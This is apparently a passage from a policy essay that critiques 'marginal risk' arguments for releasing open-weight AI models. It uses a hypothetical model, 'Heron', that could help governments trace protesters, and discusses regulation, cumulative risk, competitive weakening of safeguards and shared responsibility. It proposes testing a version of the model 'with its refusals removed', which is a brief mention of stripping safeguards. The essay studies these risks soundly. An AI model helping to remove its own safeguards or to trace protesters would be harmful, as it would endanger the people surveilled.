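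The comparison with a gun ban works for a small police force, which buys from reputable contractors and has to account for its spending. It works badly for a ministry, because the state enforces gun bans, and here the state is the user. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach companies and customers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Both governments have reasons to fear those dangers, but much less reason to limit their own surveillance.

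### Washington's decision to wait

In 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. The agency concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was too little evidence on marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, or to rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with a threshold for each risk, and act if a risk crossed its threshold. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

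The plan relied on what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction works best during that time because the ability isn't yet openly available. Based on the British figures, the runway for hacking appears to be four to seven months, which is less time than most governments need to write a rule.

The Commerce Department eventually restricted two models, but both were hosted, and the government's voluntary review reportedly excludes open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models outright nor put their developers on the Entity List. Officials were relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the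 Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes, as Commey notes, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

The supply of substitutes could still shrink. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against security and control. A developer that publishes Heron because Chinese models are available can't take it back if China later stops allowing such releases.

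### Small increases that add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that improves police tracing by no more than 5% over existing models. Twenty successive releases could each comply with the rule and together multiply the police's tracing ability by 1.05<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.7.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this "boiling frog" problem and concludes that companies or regulators need to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss, and the Centre for Future Generations objects that such a baseline shifts as new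 models are released. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Competing companies may also lower their safety standards deliberately. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are useful, but the least careful company could still lead others to weaken their safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company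 relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Marginal risk is therefore reasonable for comparing two options at a given time, but it is a poor way to control a trend. A developer can use it to decide whether withholding Heron would achieve anything this year, while a regulator keeps a fixed limit on what the police can do with all available models combined.

### Is a developer responsible if someone else would have done it?

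Suppose two companies publish equally good models in the same week, and either model alone would let a ministry trace 1,000 protesters. Each company can correctly say that without its release, the ministry would have used the other model. Each release therefore adds zero marginal risk, even though the two together cause all the harm. If zero marginal risk meant zero responsibility, neither company would be responsible for any of that harm.

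Courts have faced similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. No single company could have prevented the disease by protecting him, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. However, the companies had a duty to protect their own worker, and a developer's duty to a stranger in police footage is much less settled.

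*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for endangering everyone's lives. It also objects that this reasoning discourages cooperation. If both companies in the example had agreed to wait, the ministry would have had neither model.

The excuse that somebody else "would have done it anyway" has some merit when refusal would achieve nothing and publication would help many other people. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model with no police customer in mind has a better claim to this excuse than one whose engineers adapt the model to rank protesters. The second company takes part in the ranking, even if a competitor was ready to do it. The excuse also deserves suspicion because it usually comes from a company that profits if people believe it.

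### What to measure

The factual part of the dispute is easier to settle. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated users take to find an adequate substitute, how much harm comes from people who would act only if access were easy, and how often safeguards block legitimate work.

Researchers could test Heron by giving several teams the same footage of volunteers and the budget of a small police force. Some teams would use Heron with its refusals removed, some the best open-weight model already available, and some the video software that police forces now buy. The researchers would compare how many volunteers each team traced, how many people it wrongly identified, and what the work cost. Repeating the test with a ministry's budget would show whether more money eliminates any difference in results between the tools.

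An experiment can't show how quickly real agencies switch models. Researchers would need to follow agencies that a provider had refused or banned and record whether and when they resumed the same work, and with which model. Secret services won't cooperate, but many city police forces publish their contracts, which would show how many had bought a ready-made tool within a year. That is the figure that reversed the result for the ministry and the police force.
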